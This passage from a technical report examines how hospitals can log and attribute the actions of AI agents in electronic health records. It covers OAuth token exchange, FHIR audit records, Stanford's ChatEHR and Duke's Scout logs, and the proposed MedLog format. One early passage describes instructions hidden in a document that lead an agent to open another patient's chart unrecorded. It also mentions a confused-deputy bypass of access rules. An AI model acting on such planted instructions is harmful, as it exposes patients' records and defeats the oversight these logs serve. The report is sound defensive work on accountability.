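| Which account acted? | Osei's | The service account, then Osei's | The agent's, then Osei's |
| Was a person or an agent using it? | Unknown | Software, but not which agent if several share the account | The refill agent |
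| What did it read or change? | Three reads, a draft and a signature | The same | The same |
| On whose authority? | Osei's permissions | The hospital's general grant to the account | Osei's and the agent's permissions |
| Did anyone check the result? | A signature, perhaps the agent's | A signature from a login the agent did not have | The same |

With a service account, an auditor can answer the second question fairly well but the fourth poorly. The account also creates a security problem known as the "confused deputy". A receptionist who isn't allowed to open psychiatric notes could ask the agent to summarise one, and the EHR would allow it because refill-service has permission to open the note. To prevent this, the agent software has to check each user's permissions itself. The evidence of who asked would then be in the agent trace.

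A separate identity helps answer the fourth question but doesn't settle it. "For Osei" means that the agent was using Dr Osei's authority. It does not prove that Dr Osei asked for this refill, since one credential may cover an hour of work on many patients. An attacker could also hide instructions in a document the agent reads, a danger that security experts described to Bettelheim (*Health care's emerging risk*, 2026). If such instructions made the agent open another patient's chart, the log would still record that read as "refill-agent for Osei".

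None of the three arrangements shows whether Dr Osei compared the dose with the kidney result. The second and third do rule out the agent as the signer, provided it has no other way to use Dr Osei's login.

### The case for the clinician's login

Besides being convenient, letting an agent use a clinician's login applies the clinician's existing access rules to the agent. An EHR may have thousands of rules about who can see or do what, some of them specific to a department or a type of sensitive note. An agent that works as Dr Osei can't open a chart that is closed to Dr Osei, and when Dr Osei changes jobs, the agent's access changes too. With a service account, the IT department would have to build and maintain a separate set of permissions, and would probably make it too broad because the account serves many doctors.

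The other reason is responsibility. A refill needs a licensed prescriber, and an agent has no licence. If the log lists Dr Osei, a patient or regulator knows whom to ask. Listing an agent instead might tempt everyone involved to blame the software.

The argument against giving the agent Dr Osei's permissions is that they are far too broad for this job. The refill needs only three reads and a draft, but Dr Osei can also sign orders, prescribe opioids and open the charts of patients unrelated to the task. Hospitals gave doctors such broad access because a doctor works one screen at a time and can explain each choice afterwards. Brinsa argues that an agent's access to a patient's record should end with the task, and that permission to prepare a request to an insurer shouldn't include permission to submit it. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, told Bettelheim that an agent's credentials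 should let it do a task only for a specified time. Imprivata's recommended controls include unique identities, the fewest possible permissions and a "kill switch". A kill switch is awkward with a borrowed login, because blocking the account would also lock out the doctor.

The reply on responsibility is that putting Dr Osei's name on every entry makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because the log does not show whether Dr Osei or the agent acted. If Dr Osei denied opening a chart, or the hospital blamed Dr Osei for something the agent did unprompted, nobody could use the log to disprove the claim.

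The second reply seems decisive for audit purposes. The remaining argument for the clinician's login is that it keeps the clinician's name and permission limits, and the third arrangement can keep both. If the EHR allows only what both Dr Osei and the agent may do, the agent still can't open a chart that is closed to Dr Osei. The practical objection is harder to answer, because an EHR that accepts only one identity per request cannot support the third arrangement. A hospital with such an EHR has to choose between the other two, and a service account with narrow permissions and a reliable record of who made each request is probably better for tasks such as refills. The borrowed login is easier to defend for an agent that only answers a doctor's questions about a chart, because the doctor's own permissions are the right limit and the agent changes nothing.

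### Putting two names in one credential

Engineers have had a standard way to express the third arrangement since 2020. When a program connects to a data interface, it usually presents a token, a short-lived digital pass from a login server. OAuth is the common standard for such tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular task.

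RFC 8693 distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user receives a token naming only the user, and is "indistinguishable" from that person to the system that accepts the token. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token can name both. An agent that simply uses a doctor's login is therefore impersonating the doctor in the RFC's terms, even though this arrangement is called "delegated identity". The survey's category may cover both impersonation and delegation, so some of the 35% could be keeping better records than the label suggests.

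For the refill, the exchange could work like this:

1. Dr Osei logs in, and the login server issues a token for Dr Osei.
2. The agent sends the server that token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token".
3. The server checks both. Dr Osei's token may contain a "may_act" entry, which lists who is authorised to act for Dr Osei.
4. The server issues a new token with both names, and the agent presents it to the EHR's data interface.

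The contents of the new token, much simplified, would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "dr.osei@hospital.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refill-agent@hospital.example" },
  "scope": "read-medications read-labs read-notes draft-orders",
  "exp": "09:19:00"
}
```

In the token, the "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, and the "act" field identifies the agent as the actor. The scope limits what the agent can do and excludes signing, and the token expires five minutes after the task begins. Jones and colleagues suggest such limits to reduce the potential for abuse.

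The second step is easy to get wrong. If the agent sends only Dr Osei's token, the server can issue an impersonation token but not a delegation token. If the agent sends its own token as well, whether the new token names both of them depends on the server's configuration. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. If the hospital cancels Dr Osei's token at 9:15, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the system is built to cancel it too.

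An agent may hand part of a task to a second agent. RFC 8693 can represent this by nesting one "act" entry inside another, with the current actor outermost and earlier actors further in. An investigator could read this history from the token, but the EHR must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request.

Two proposals from 2026 try to fill the gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications supply useful parts, including the "act" entry, but no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token or to classify actors by type. RFC 8693 also has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of agents from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to do this, which differ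 in how much of the chain each recipient sees. Both proposals are drafts by individuals. Anyone may submit such drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produced RFC 8693, and they lapse after about six months unless renewed. The April version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many US organisations follow, began work on the same problem in 2026. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and invited comments until early April. One question in the paper was how to tie an agent's actions back to the person who authorised them. The paper outlines a possible project and contains no requirements that a hospital could copy into a contract.

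### Writing both names into the log

When a token contains two names, the log entry will include both only if the EHR or its data interface copies them there; RFC 8693 does not cover logging. In health care, the obvious place to record the names is FHIR's AuditEvent.

An AuditEvent can name both participants, but its core fields can't record that one acted for the other. A change request to HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, raised this problem using the example of two practitioners working for two different organisations. A reader of the log couldn't tell which practitioner worked for which organisation. HL7 has since added an optional extension, "OnBehalfOf", which attaches to a participant and points to the party it acts for. Version 5.2.0 of HL7's list of extensions labels it experimental, with draft status and a maturity level of 1, near the bottom of HL7's scale.

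With the extension, the entry for saving the draft might look like this, in simplified form:

| AuditEvent field | Content |
|---|---|
| action | Create |
| recorded | 9:14:15 |
| outcome | Success |
| patient | 4471 |
| agent (first) | Refill agent, a device; *on behalf of* Dr Osei |
| agent (second) | Dr Osei, a practitioner; requestor: yes |
| policy (for the first agent) | Identifier of the token it used |
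| basedOn | Dr Osei's refill request, number 310 |
| source | The hospital's FHIR server |
| entity | Draft metformin order, number 88 |

The "basedOn" line would help most in establishing authority, because it ties the draft to one request instead of a general permission. It works only if the hospital stores requests to agents as records that an entry can point to. The token identifier is also useful, because an investigator could use it to match the entry to the login server's records without relying on timestamps. IHE has a pattern for recording in an AuditEvent the OAuth token that authorised an action.

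According to HL7's list, the extension can point to organisations, care teams, patients, practitioners and people related to a patient. It cannot point to devices, which could matter as hospitals connect agents to each other. If the refill agent passed the kidney test to a second agent for interpretation, the second agent's standard log entry could record that it acted for Dr Osei but not that it acted for the refill agent, even though the token could contain the whole chain.

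FHIR has another record, called Provenance, which does have an "on behalf of" field at its core. The two overlap, but HL7 gives them different purposes. An AuditEvent records that something happened, including a read. A Provenance record explains how a piece of data came to be in its current state, so opening a lab result would not normally produce one. For the draft order, it might contain:

| Provenance field | Content |
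|---|---|
| target | Draft metformin order, number 88 |
| recorded | 9:14:15 |
| activity | Create |
| agent | Refill agent, as author; *on behalf of* Dr Osei |
| entity (sources) | Medication list, kidney test, last visit note |

After the signature at 9:14:19, the EHR could add a second Provenance record that names Dr Osei as the person who verified the order. Anyone who opened the order a year later could then see who drafted it, who accepted it and what the draft relied on, without needing the audit log. Hospitals tightly restrict access to that log because it is very sensitive.

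The list of sources in the Provenance record may not show whether the agent took the kidney test into account, a question the EHR's log also left open. The application that creates or changes the data prepares the Provenance record, and here that application is the agent's own software. If the developer wrote the software to list everything the agent fetched, the kidney test would appear even if the agent had dropped it before the second model call. The FHIR server, a separate system, writes the AuditEvent. An investigator should therefore trust the AuditEvent more than the Provenance record about what the agent opened, and check the gateway's log for what reached the model.

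### Labels on AI-generated data

HL7 is also working on a simpler measure, a guide called *AI Transparency on FHIR* for labeling any record that AI has influenced. A system that follows the guide must add the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence Asserted") to the record's security labels, so anyone checking for AI can look at the record instead of searching through logs. A developer can also label a single part of a record, such as one AI-written comment in a doctor's lab report.

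The code is deliberately broad and, according to HL7, covers any influence by any kind of AI. A separate code covers dictation, which may or may not involve AI. Dr Osei's metformin order would have the same label whether the agent chose the dose or only copied the last prescription. If Dr Osei corrected the dose before signing, the AI would still have influenced the order, so the label should stay.

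The guide also defines a more detailed "AI Provenance" record, which lists the model, the data it received and its output. Systems that follow the guide must include the label, but they must include the Provenance record only if a more specific set of rules requires it. A minimal implementation would therefore show that AI had some part in the order, but not which AI or on whose behalf it acted. The label also can't show reads, because the refill agent didn't change the three records it opened. A patient who wanted to know whether software had looked at a psychiatric note would still need the audit log.

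The guide is not final. HL7 put it to a member ballot in January 2026, in an edition for FHIR release 4, which most American EHRs use. It already has some users. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the programme of a weekly demonstration series, lists a walkthrough of the guide on 6 August that included a live rollout in German outpatient care.

### Agents built into the EHR

Tokens and FHIR records matter most for agents that reach the EHR from outside, but EHR companies now sell their own agents. Epic announced three in 2025: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. Oracle Health sells one that drafts notes from conversations with patients. An agent inside the EHR may never use the FHIR interface or need an OAuth token, so the company alone decides how the audit log records its steps.

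The companies' public descriptions focus on what these agents do, and Epic keeps most of its technical documentation on a site for customers. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out whether the user field for such an agent lists the clinician, a system account or both. US certification doesn't show which, because it requires only one identity per entry.

A FHIR export wouldn't necessarily help either. HL7 intends AuditEvent to supplement other audit logs or provide a common way of reading them, not to replace them. An EHR can convert its internal log into AuditEvents on request. But if the internal log has only one user field, and that field contains "Osei", the converted entry can't include the agent, because the EHR never recorded it.

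Before buying an agent, a hospital can test whether the audit log distinguishes the agent's actions from the clinician's. Its staff can create a fictitious patient in a test copy of the EHR, ask the agent to prepare a refill, sign the order by hand and then export the log. If all five resulting entries have the same user and nothing else distinguishes the agent's four from the one for the signature, the hospital should expect the same for real patients.

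## Stanford's ChatEHR: logging model calls and their cost

A hospital that builds its own AI platform can choose what to log instead of relying on what an EHR company records. Stanford Health Care did so with ChatEHR, which lets staff use a language model to ask questions about a patient's record from a tab inside Epic. An earlier Stanford tool, SecureGPT, was a separate website where staff had to paste in the relevant parts of the chart.

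ChatEHR also runs automations, which apply fixed instructions to many records without anyone typing a question. One screens inpatients for hospice care and another looks for infections after surgery. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford built seven automations in a year and a half. In September 2025, Stanford opened the chat interface to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions.

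The last figure is probably a count of answers. For the same period, Shah and colleagues report 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers, and they define a session as a conversation. A small slip like this matters when someone compares two logs, because a row may represent a conversation in one and a single answer in the other.

Use has since grown to a total of more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, according to Shah Lab's web page *ChatEHR*. The chat interface accounts for 40% of use, and the programming interfaces that serve the automations account for the other 60%.

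### The path of one question

Suppose Dr Osei's hospital copied Stanford's design, and Dr Osei asks whether a patient's kidney function has declined since the patient started metformin. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the architecture. The question would pass through it like this:

1. Dr Osei opens the tab in the patient's chart and selects lab results and medication orders from the past two years. An integration service passes Dr Osei's credentials and the patient's identity from Epic to the platform.
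2. The interface sends the question to a function server, which coordinates the work.
3. The function server calls a data service, which fetches the selected parts of the record through FHIR and converts them into a format that suits a language model.
4. The function server sends the question and the data to the model gateway, which Stanford calls its LLM router. The gateway chooses a model and passes the request on.
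5. The answer appears in the chat window, where Dr Osei can give it a thumbs up or down.

Stanford HAI describes logging at the integration service and the gateway, but doesn't list the fields or mention Epic's own audit log. Shah and colleagues also describe a session log, which contains the chosen data sources and time range, each question and answer, and any rating.

The data service should have its own log, partly because it caches frequently used data. If the cache holds parts of a patient's record, Dr Osei's second question might not trigger a new read through FHIR. An investigator would then find two answers about the patient but only one read, and could wrongly conclude that an entry was missing.

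At the gateway, by contrast, one question can produce several model calls. When a record is too long for the chosen model, the platform splits it and sends the pieces in parallel. The choice of model also depends on the length, so two questions about the same patient may go to different models. Dr Osei sees one answer each time, and only the log can show which models produced it.

ChatEHR's chat interface is simpler to audit than the refill agent, because the user and the platform's code decide what to fetch and the model mainly answers questions. Automations are harder to attribute to a person, because a schedule or a hospital event can start them. The log needs to include the automation's name and version, and the hospital needs a record of who approved it.

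### Is it running, is it right, is it useful?

Stanford uses its logs mostly to monitor the platform. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital's framework, which covers system integrity, performance and impact. Each monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do.

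System integrity means that the software runs without faults. Every automation job logs how long it took, the tokens it used and any error codes. Stanford also periodically fetches some patients' data again and compares it with an earlier copy, which can reveal a broken data feed that produced no error code. In the chat interface's logs, most answers took under 20 seconds, and those based on large records took up to 50 seconds. For the most complex records, assembling the data took over 95% of the response time, so a faster model would have saved little time.

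Performance means that the output is still accurate. Of the suggestions clinicians gave feedback on, they agreed with 81% from the hospice automation and 77.9% from an automation that finds surgical patients who may need a hospital physician's help. The chat interface gets much less feedback, with only about 5% of users rating answers. Two-thirds of the ratings are positive. Users who rate answers may well differ from those who don't, so Shah and colleagues also check the content of the answers.

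Model charges for the chat interface are about $1,500 a month, an average of $0.16 per question. That fits the logged use of roughly 100 people asking three questions each a day. The estimated benefit of $2.2 million a year is much less certain because it assumes that each question saves a doctor ten minutes. This can't be confirmed from the logs, which don't include how long the same search would have taken by hand.

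### Estimating errors from session logs

Shah and colleagues estimate that the average ChatEHR summary contains 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the record, such as a mention of a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, for example by giving a lab value as 5.0 when the chart has 3.5.

The researchers took a 10% sample of the conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025, which contained 2,387 answers. A language model sorted the questions by type and identified 719 requests for a summary. Software then cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieved up to 200 of the record passages closest to it in meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether these supported each clinically relevant fact in the summary. The researchers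 used another prompt to classify the unsupported claims as hallucinations or inaccuracies.

Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. In the July pilot, 447 summaries averaged 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies per summary, so the wider launch did not make the summaries noticeably worse. Reviewers who manually checked the pilot found that the errors mostly involved the order of events, confused numbers, the wrong person in a role or a wrongly inferred care plan.

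These are a language model's judgements about another model's output, and they can err in both directions. If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, a true statement counts as a hallucination. The sorting of questions is also imprecise. In a test of 100 questions, clinicians agreed with the assigned language task only 69.5% of the time, and an example in the published sorting prompt labels a request for a discharge summary as text classification instead of summarisation. I trust the comparison between the pilot and the launch more than the exact averages because the method was the same both times.

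Such a check requires the full text of the answers, which Stanford keeps, and the record as it stood when the model read it. The session log lists a selection such as "lab results, past two years", but if a lab corrects a result the next day, the same selection will return different data.

### What to record for each model call

A hospital that wants to use its gateway log for both monitoring and investigations needs roughly these fields, shown here for Dr Osei's question:

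| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Question ID and call ID | Question 5512, call 1 | Groups the calls behind one answer |
| Start and end time | 10:02:11 to 10:02:19 | Matches the call to other logs and gives the latency |
| Requester | Dr Osei, through the chat interface | Shows who asked, or which automation ran |
| Patient | 4471 | Finds every call about one patient |
| Data sent | Reference to a stored copy | Shows what the model had in front of it |
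| Instructions | Version 12 of the hospital's standard prompt | Identifies answers affected by a faulty prompt |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Shows which model answered |
| Response | Reference to a stored copy | Allows later checks for errors |
| Tokens | 60,000 input, 800 output | Gives the cost |
| Provider's request ID and name of the API key | Request 88213, key "chat-production" | Matches the call to the provider's records |
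| Result | Success, first attempt | Separates failures and retries from normal calls |

MedLog, a proposed common log for medical AI, would standardise much of this information.

Scout, a similar tool at Duke University's health system, shows why someone other than a tool's developers should hold a copy of the log. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Scout links each task to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. But Duke's security review found that people outside the project could not independently verify the log, so the developers also sent the prompts and responses to the health system's central logging software.

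### The cost of a call

Providers usually charge separately for input tokens, which include the patient's data, and output tokens, which make up the answer. With invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, Dr Osei's call costs:

- Input: 60,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.180
- Output: 800 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.012
- Total: $0.192

The answer accounts for only about 6% of the total cost, even though an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Most of the cost comes from reading the chart, so cost roughly indicates how much of a record the model received. At Duke, the median task cost $1.51 when it covered a patient's whole history and $0.13 when it covered 30 days. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke removed the shortcut for searching the whole history, partly to save money, though users can still enter the dates by hand.

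Prices change quickly, so a log should record the token counts and the model's name as well as the dollar cost. Duke's estimates use prices from late 2025 and early 2026, and token prices for the models it used have since fallen by more than 70%.

A model call's cost is almost no help in working out what happened to the record. A call can cost $0.192 whether it summarises a chart for a doctor who ignores the summary or drafts an order that the doctor signs. Saving that order in the EHR is the most consequential step, but it uses no tokens and so adds nothing to the cost.

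### Comparing the bill with the log

The bill is more useful for finding calls that the hospital failed to log. Suppose that the provider bills Dr Osei's hospital for 1,000 calls in one day, all the same size as the one above, and the gateway logged 940:

| | Provider's bill | Gateway log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |
| Input tokens | 60,000,000 | 56,400,000 | 3,600,000 |
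| Output tokens | 800,000 | 752,000 | 48,000 |
| Cost | $192.00 | $180.48 | $11.52 |

The $11.52 gap is financially trivial, but it would matter to a privacy officer because it could mean that 60 patients' data went to a model without an entry in the gateway's log.

The discrepancy may have a harmless cause, such as the provider counting days in a different time zone or the gateway logging a call and its retries as one entry. More seriously, a developer's script may have used the hospital's API key to call the provider directly. Grouping the provider's figures by key and by minute can help narrow down the cause. If all 60 calls used a test key at two in the morning, someone can ask the key's owner about them. The hospital could find out whose data were sent only if the script or the provider kept a copy.

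The comparison works only if the two figures come from separate sources. Duke estimated its costs by applying list prices to the usage recorded in Scout's log, which is a sensible way to plan a budget but cannot reveal calls missing from the log. The log also lacked token counts for 5.6% of tasks. A hospital with such gaps would struggle to tell whether a call was logged without a token count or not logged at all.

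Matching totals don't prove that a log is complete either, because duplicates can hide omissions. Yeh and colleagues found 1,403 repeated records among 82,171 in Scout's log. They also compared two extracts of Scout's usage data and found 2,635 users in one and 2,534 in the other. Almost all of the difference came from the period before the system-wide launch, when Duke recorded access less systematically. Where the provider supplies request IDs, matching individual calls by ID is a better check.

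Some model use won't appear on the gateway's bill. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a plugin that lets clinicians sign in to their own Epic accounts and ask ChatGPT about patients. Those model calls presumably run on OpenAI's side without passing through a hospital's gateway. To trace this use, the hospital would have to check its FHIR interface log, which should contain the reads, and whatever records OpenAI provides.

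### After the answer appears

With all these fields, the hospital could tell that someone using Dr Osei's login asked about patient 4471, which data the platform sent and which model generated the answer. It would know much less about what Dr Osei did next, such as checking the answer against the lab results, pasting it into a note or closing the window.

The EHR's log can fill part of this gap. If Dr Osei saves a note at 10:06 that contains two sentences from the 10:02 answer, the stored response would show where they came from, though not whether Dr Osei checked them first. Stanford tracks what follows some of its automations. Of the patients whom the hospice automation flagged and a clinician confirmed, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care. Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents, because they expect users to check less as they get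 used to the tool.

ChatEHR's chat interface makes attribution easier by mostly leaving changes to people. When a tool is read-only, any change to the chart must come from a person or other software. Stanford HAI describes the platform's access to the EHR as "read" access, and answers appear in a chat window instead of the chart. That description doesn't rule out automations writing to the EHR, and Stanford's guidance is for automations to deliver their output into existing workflows. OpenAI says more explicitly that its plugin currently cannot update records, place orders or message patients.

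Hyperscribe, an agent from the EHR company Canvas Medical, does write to the chart. It listens to a consultation and turns what it hears into commands, including one that creates a medication order. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), most of whom don't work at Stanford, describe its log in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. The log labels each model call with its stage in this process, so if an order contains the wrong dose, an investigator can check whether the agent misheard the conversation, misunderstood the instruction or filled in the wrong value. The log includes prompts, responses, token counts, timing and model settings, but only when someone has switched on audit logging.

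## MedLog: a proposed common log for medical AI

Stanford and Duke each chose their own fields for logging model calls, so anyone combining the two hospitals' logs must first work out which fields match. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, 2025) introduced MedLog, a proposed common format that any hospital could use for any kind of medical AI. The paper's large group of co-authors now includes a member of Stanford's ChatEHR team and employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

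### A syslog for medicine

MedLog's developers compare medicine with ordinary computing, which has long had a shared logging protocol called syslog. Servers, routers and programs from different companies use it to send notices of events, such as a failed login, to a central log. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) defines a message format that each company can extend. The developers argue that hospitals have no equivalent for AI, and therefore no standard way to record who uses a model, for whom, when and how.

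EHR audit logs don't fill this gap because they have no field for the model, its instructions or its response. MedLog's developers treat these logs mainly as a precedent, since the logs show that hospitals can record individual events on a large scale.

Some medical software already sends its audit messages through syslog. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), part of the standard for medical images, specifies how to put an audit message inside a syslog message. Syslog would be awkward for logging model calls because prompts can be too long. Over an encrypted connection, the receiving software must accept messages of 2 kilobytes and should accept at least 8, but a prompt containing a few visit notes can easily be longer than that. The receiving software may cut off or discard a message longer than it supports without notifying the sender. MedLog's specification uses ordinary web requests instead.

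### Nine fields for one model call

MedLog's basic unit is one model call. In the refill, the second of the agent's three calls contained what the agent had read and returned the draft order. Its record might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

| Field | What it describes | Second call of the refill |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, time, protocol version and the system involved | Event E3 in run R7, 9:14:07 |
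| Model | The model that answered | Name, version and settings |
| User | Whoever or whatever called the model | The refill agent, and perhaps Dr Osei |
| Target | Whom or what the call concerns | Patient 4471 |
| Inputs | What the model received | Instructions, medication list, kidney test, visit note |
| Artifacts | Intermediate products, such as retrieved documents or reasoning | The model's reasoning about the dose, if the hospital keeps it |
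| Outputs | What a clinician or patient sees | Draft metformin order, number 88 |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards | Order signed at 9:14:19 |
| Feedback | The user's reaction | None, unless Dr Osei rates or corrects the draft |

The inputs field could show whether the kidney result reached the model, if the agent's developer fills it with what the agent sent to the model and not everything it fetched. The inputs field is an empty object in the sample message of the *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard lab behind the project. Developers apparently have a lot of freedom in what they record there.

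The specification reserves the outputs field for content shown to a human user. The refill agent's first call returned a list of records to fetch from the chart, which went straight to the agent software. That response seems to belong under artifacts, which are optional. A hospital could therefore follow the specification without keeping a copy of the list.

### How a record comes together

The software writes the nine fields in stages. The specification has separate messages for the start of a call, an artifact, an output, an outcome and feedback. Each message is write-once, so later messages add to the record without replacing earlier ones. This suits medicine, where the outcome of a prescription may not be known for months.

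The opening message contains the model, user, target and inputs. If the model times out, the log still has the opening message but no output. A privacy officer could see that the hospital tried to send a patient's data to a model, even though no clinician got an answer. But an opening message alone doesn't show that the call failed, because the output message may have gone missing.

Three identifiers connect the messages. Every message has its own event ID. A run ID stays constant across all the messages in one run, and a parent event ID points to the earlier message that the new one expands on. The agent's developer could use them like this for the refill:

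| Message | Event | Run | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call starts | E1 | R7 | none |
| Artifact: list of records to fetch | E2 | R7 | E1 |
| Second call starts | E3 | R7 | E2 |
| Output: draft order | E4 | R7 | E3 |
| Third call starts | E5 | R7 | E4 |
| Output: message to Dr Osei | E6 | R7 | E5 |
| Outcome: order signed | E7 | R7 | E4 |

An investigator could start from the signature and follow the parent column back to the draft, the second call and the list of records that prompted it. With timestamps alone, the investigator would have to guess at these links whenever the agent handled several patients at once.

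However, the specification requires only the event ID. A message about an outcome could omit both the run and the parent and still be valid, but nobody could tell which model call it concerned. A hospital that adopts MedLog for agents should require the run ID.

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a syslog extension that lets a recipient check who sent a message, whether anyone has altered it and whether any messages are missing. MedLog could also add support for these checks, since the top-level fields of its messages include no signature or sequence number for them.

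### Four pilots

The 2025 abstract described only a design. By June 2026, Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a short project notice, reported four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam.

| Site | What the model did | Period | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Hospital of Bern | Predicted circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | Three months | 212 | 223,840 |
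| Hospital for Tropical Diseases, Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus, using a wearable sensor | Varied by patient | 15 | 3,406 |
| UC San Diego Health | Extracted answers from charts for a sepsis quality report | Three months | 60, of whom 48 needed the model | 3,766 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Predicted missed appointments | May to December 2025 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The most worrying finding came from the Bern pilot, where the model recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, partly from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing. The developers found that in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the risk score should have been high, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last lactate result grew older. Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, and the model had partly learned to treat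 a recent test as a sign of danger. A clinician could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement when it fell only because nobody had tested the patient lately. An earlier evaluation on stored data had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing.

In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering. Most of the model's training data came from the first five days in hospital, so it included few recoveries. The software created a record only when the model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%. The log could therefore show false alarms, but not deteriorations the model missed.

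San Diego's system asked a language model, Llama 3.1, each question seven times and took the majority answer. The 3,766 records match 538 rounds of seven. The seven answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% of the time on whether a patient had severe sepsis. The model could give the same wrong answer all seven times, so these figures don't measure its accuracy.

In New York, patients missed more appointments during severe weather, and the model became worse at predicting who would miss one. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who misses an appointment above a random one who attends, was 0.646 overall. It fell by as much as 0.084 during some weather events, which is more than half of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.5.

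Only San Diego's pilot used a language model, and none of the four involved an agent that changed patients' charts. New York's came closest, as Epic stores each prediction with the appointment. The sites also adapted the format. Bern stored each record as a row in a table, and San Diego saved each batch of records as a file. The pilots are good evidence that logging every call can expose faults that testing before launch missed. They provide little evidence about whether MedLog can reconstruct a task like the refill, and the developers list a demonstration with agents as future work.

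### Who was behind the call

MedLog requires the user field to identify only the immediate calling process. The field also identifies the human behind that process "when possible". For the refill, a record that lists only the refill agent would meet the requirement.

If the agent uses Dr Osei's login, the EHR's log contains the name missing from MedLog, provided that someone can match the entries. If the agent uses a service account, both logs may identify only software until Dr Osei signs the order. In that case, MedLog would add a lot of detail about the model but would not record who asked for the refill.

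There is a reasonable case for making the person's name optional in each record. Bern's model ran every five minutes and New York's ran overnight, so a required name would have been blank or misleading in most of the pilots' three million records. A better rule might require each record to identify either the person who made the request or the schedule or event that started the call.

The developers also allow a minimal version for hospitals with few resources. It would record only the header, model and outputs, and so omit the user. This doesn't quite match the API specification, which requires a user, a target and inputs in the opening message.

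Each MedLog record covers one model call, so the saved draft and the signature appear in it only if someone adds them as artifacts or outcomes, probably by copying them from the EHR's log. The EHR's log remains the better evidence of what changed.

It is also hard to tell from records whether an AI's output led to an outcome, as the Bern pilot shows. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of the circulatory alarms, compared with 60% at similar moments without an alarm. After adjusting for the time since the previous test, the developers estimated that the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but the records would look the same if doctors had noticed the deterioration independently and ordered the tests for that reason.

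The developers acknowledge this and suggest that hospitals grade how strong each link is. The signature on order 88 has a strong link to the draft, because both belong to the same order. A decline in the patient's kidney function three months later would have a much weaker link to the model call. Even the strong link doesn't show whether Dr Osei relied on the draft or had already decided on that dose.

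The feedback field might help with that, but clinicians rarely fill in such fields outside a study. In Ho Chi Minh City, 1,105 of the 3,406 records had a clinician's comments, which came from study staff who were not treating the patients. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital tested with 28 doctors and then opened to the whole hospital. The assistant gained 1,028 users in five months, while the volume of feedback fell. An empty feedback field could mean that Dr Osei checked the draft and agreed with it, or that Dr Osei did not read it.

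HL7's label for AI-influenced data has similar limits. It doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output, and it relies on the software that produces the data to declare that AI was involved. MedLog can depend less on such declarations because a hospital can create the records at its model gateway without changing each application. It still wouldn't capture a doctor pasting part of a chart into a chatbot on a personal phone.

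### How much to keep

The developers expect a hospital to generate gigabytes to terabytes of MedLog data a day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog, and agents will push this up. The developers suggest several ways to limit the amount:

- full detail during pilots and after a model update, then only a sample or the riskier calls
- long-lived summaries, with the detailed material deleted sooner
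- references to data in the EHR instead of copies

HL7 similarly warned in an earlier draft of its AI guide that recording the whole process is "very verbose" and may not be justified after a model's initial use.

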